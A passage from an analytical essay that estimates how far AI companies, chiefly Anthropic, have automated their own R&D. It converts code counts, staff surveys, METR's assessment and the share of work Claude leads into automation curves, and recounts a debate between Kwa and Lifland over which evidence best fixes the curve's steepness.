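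Counts of code don't rely on self-reports. In a July 2026 note, Kwa used the eightfold rise in merged code from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* to put a lower limit on ρ and to estimate how much more research each person gets done. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and is a moderately good substitute for their other work, Kwa estimates that each person gets about 2.8 times as much research done, which is the square root of 8.

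This estimate barely depends on how easily coding and researchers' other work substitute for each other, and it stays within 3% of 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions. If the two strongly complement each other, coding must become enormously faster to produce eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they substitute easily, a smaller speed-up is enough, but researchers gain more from the extra code.

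The uplift estimate depends much more on what the extra code is worth. Adjusting for AI helping less with important code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. In METR's trial, developers with access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for comparable work. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2. Staff also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a display of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

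In the same counts, code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Taking square roots gives uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8, so uplift minus 1 tripled in six months, an average doubling time of 3.6 months. That agrees well with the corrected survey figure. But most of the increase came in the first quarter of 2026, when Mythos Preview arrived, so growth was faster than the average in that quarter and slower in the next.

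### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure that looks like a point on an automation curve. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their R&D is done by AI. Anthropic estimates, relying on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

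Taken as automated shares, these figures mean that the odds rose at least 35-fold in six months. The two points also illustrate how little early data reveal about the tail:

| Curve over time through 1% and 26% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Logistic | October 2026 | about June 2027 |
| Straight line | February 2027 | early 2028 |

The date given by the exponential curve has already passed without any such announcement from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the commentator Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. His forecast falls between those given by the logistic curve and the straight line. It may turn out to be right, but it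 depends heavily on the choice of curve.

The share also depends heavily on counting only work that AI "led". According to 界面's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at or above the level of "AI collaboration". A forecaster who counted all of that as automated would put the odds at 9 or more instead of 0.35. In log-odds, lowering the threshold from leading to collaborating changes the share almost as much as the progress between February and August did.

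Neither level measures the share of tasks AI can do, which is what an automation curve describes. Staff may not have given Claude all the work it could lead, and people may still do some of the tasks in projects Claude leads.

### A doubled pace of progress

The most recent evidence concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks in which a small team studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis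 includes other companies' models. METR saw much more evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative.

To place this on an automation curve, a forecaster has to infer the increase in labour from the pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both chips and algorithms, and only algorithms have sped up, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. If experiments and labour contribute equally to algorithmic research, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Several months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, so Cotra guesses that the labour uplift is now about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

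Under Amdahl's law, uplifts of 4 to 10 correspond to automated shares of 75% to 90%, while Anthropic's automated share of 26% would give an uplift of 1.35. These estimates can't both be right if they measure the same share. The most likely explanation for the gap is that AI does much of the work in projects that people still lead.

Researchers disagree about how much AI would have to raise labour productivity to double overall progress. Anthropic has suggested that it would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly 40x if the observed figure was the survey's 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers this far too high and guesses 5x. He thinks the AI Futures Project's model would give about 8x, and Kwa's calculation gives 3.5x. Across these estimates, a doubling of progress could mean that AI does anywhere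 from 71% to 97.5% of the work.

These disagreements matter a lot for the shape, because a straight line and a logistic still look alike at an automated share of 71% but differ greatly at 97.5%. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so even well-informed forecasters had little idea where AI R&D was on the curve.

### Turning the evidence into a steepness

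The next table converts each source into the rate at which the log-odds of automation rise, and then into 1/v, where a smaller value means a steeper curve. The conversion requires a growth rate for effective compute, and the table gives two: METR's 13-fold a year for early 2026, and the 45-fold that Kwa used when he backtested a logistic curve against rough estimates for 2025. In that backtest, the automated share rises from 20% to 37.5% in a year.

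| Evidence | Log-odds gained per year | 1/v at 13-fold growth | 1/v at 45-fold growth | Years from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker ratings (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.41 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 11 |
| Kwa's backtest, 20% to 37.5% | 0.88 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Uplift, 5-month doubling (Kokotajlo) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Code per person at Anthropic | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic survey, 1.25 to 4 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
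| Share of research that Claude leads | at least 7.1 | under 0.4 | under 0.6 | under 0.7 |

METR's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. Kwa's backtest falls just outside that range at the growth rate he used. At 13-fold growth, it falls well inside, and Kokotajlo's doubling time puts the curve close to the steep end. The survey and the share that Claude leads imply curves far steeper than any METR considered, and the worker ratings imply a much flatter one.

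The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Mertens and colleagues measured how often models that are now more than a year old gave acceptable answers to short written problems from across the economy. Kokotajlo's doubling time is for coding, which AI learned early and which probably has a steeper curve than research as a whole. Anthropic's figure covers all its AI R&D but counts only work that Claude leads. These curves need not be equally steep, even if every measurement were perfect.

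"Uplift" can also mean either more engineers or faster ones. The AI Futures Project's model distinguishes the two, and treats having four times as many engineers as equivalent to having engineers who work twice as fast. Engineers who work four times as fast are then equivalent to 16 times as many. A survey answer of 4 therefore gives odds of automation of 3 if it refers to the number of engineers, but 15 if it refers to their speed.

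Adoption probably explains most of the extreme value from Anthropic's shares. When AI becomes good enough to lead a kind of project, staff learn what it can do, build tools around it and then change their habits quickly. Measured use can therefore stay near zero while ability rises, then catch up within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similarly rapid growth in its researchers' use of coding agents, but OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures because research has many other bottlenecks. If Anthropic's share is now catching up with what Claude could already do, its growth should slow well before it reaches 99%.

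Uncertainty about effective compute affects every row. Going from 13-fold to 45-fold growth raises 1/v by almost half. Growth also hasn't been steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled again in the past year, and growth before that was 13-fold, the recent values of 1/v in the 13-fold column should double. Kokotajlo's value would rise to 3.1, near the middle of METR's range, while the value from Claude's shares would still be only about 0.7.

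The last column doesn't depend on how fast effective compute grows, as long as the growth rate is constant. A forecaster who expects steady growth can extrapolate uplift over time and ignore the curve's steepness. But forecasters most want a model when chips run short or AI speeds up its own development, and in those cases they need the steepness.

### Can uplift settle the matter?

Lifland and Kwa argued about this in the discussion of METR's February 2026 note. Kwa thought that even rough measures of uplift could narrow forecasts more than the time horizon does. His main argument was a backtest. If AI could do at most 20% of AI R&D at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the curve has to be fairly steep to have risen that much in one year. By his calculation, AI would then reach 95% before about 2045, which is evidence against the later dates the AI Futures Project's model gave under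 some settings.

The backtest gives only a minimum steepness, because the share at the start of 2025 may have been well below 20%. If it was 10%, 1/v would be 2.3 instead of 4.3. The 37.5% figure is equally uncertain. It corresponds to an uplift of 1.6, which Kwa took from the AI Futures Project's website. Lifland replied that the site was out of date and that the uplift should have been 1.8. That correction alone raises the share to 44% and lowers 1/v to 3.3.

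Lifland doubted that uplift would give much narrower forecasts. He thought there was very little evidence about how large uplift was, what trend it followed, or whether a logistic curve was the right way to convert automation into uplift. Kwa partly agreed, and thought most of the remaining uncertainty was about whether later tasks will be as easy to automate as the early ones, which a backtest on early tasks can't resolve. Both agreed that uplift might become the better guide by the end of 2026.

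Lifland also noted that his group's model used its logistic curve only to estimate how much partial automation speeds up progress. But since the summer revision, the AI Futures Project has preferred to use uplift to set the compute needed for full coding automation, so the assumed shape of the curve now helps to determine the date of full automation as well as the path to it. Kwa seems to have won the argument about which data to use, but his concession about the later tasks now applies to both models.

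Data from higher up the curve would be more informative. Suppose a logistic curve with a 1/v of 1.54 and a straight line both pass through 50% with the same slope. After another 1.2 OOMs, the logistic is at 86% and the straight line is at 95%, only nine percentage points higher. But under Amdahl's law, the speed-up is 7x on the logistic and almost 20x on the straight line. If Cotra's estimates are roughly right, AI companies are already in this region.

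Even a well-measured uplift of 20 wouldn't settle the choice of curve if forecasters knew only when it occurred. The logistic would give the same uplift on the same date if effective compute had grown about 1.6 times as fast as they thought, which is well within METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Forecasters could avoid this problem by plotting uplift against a capabilities index instead of the date, but the index would have to rise by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, as the AI Futures Project's model assumes.
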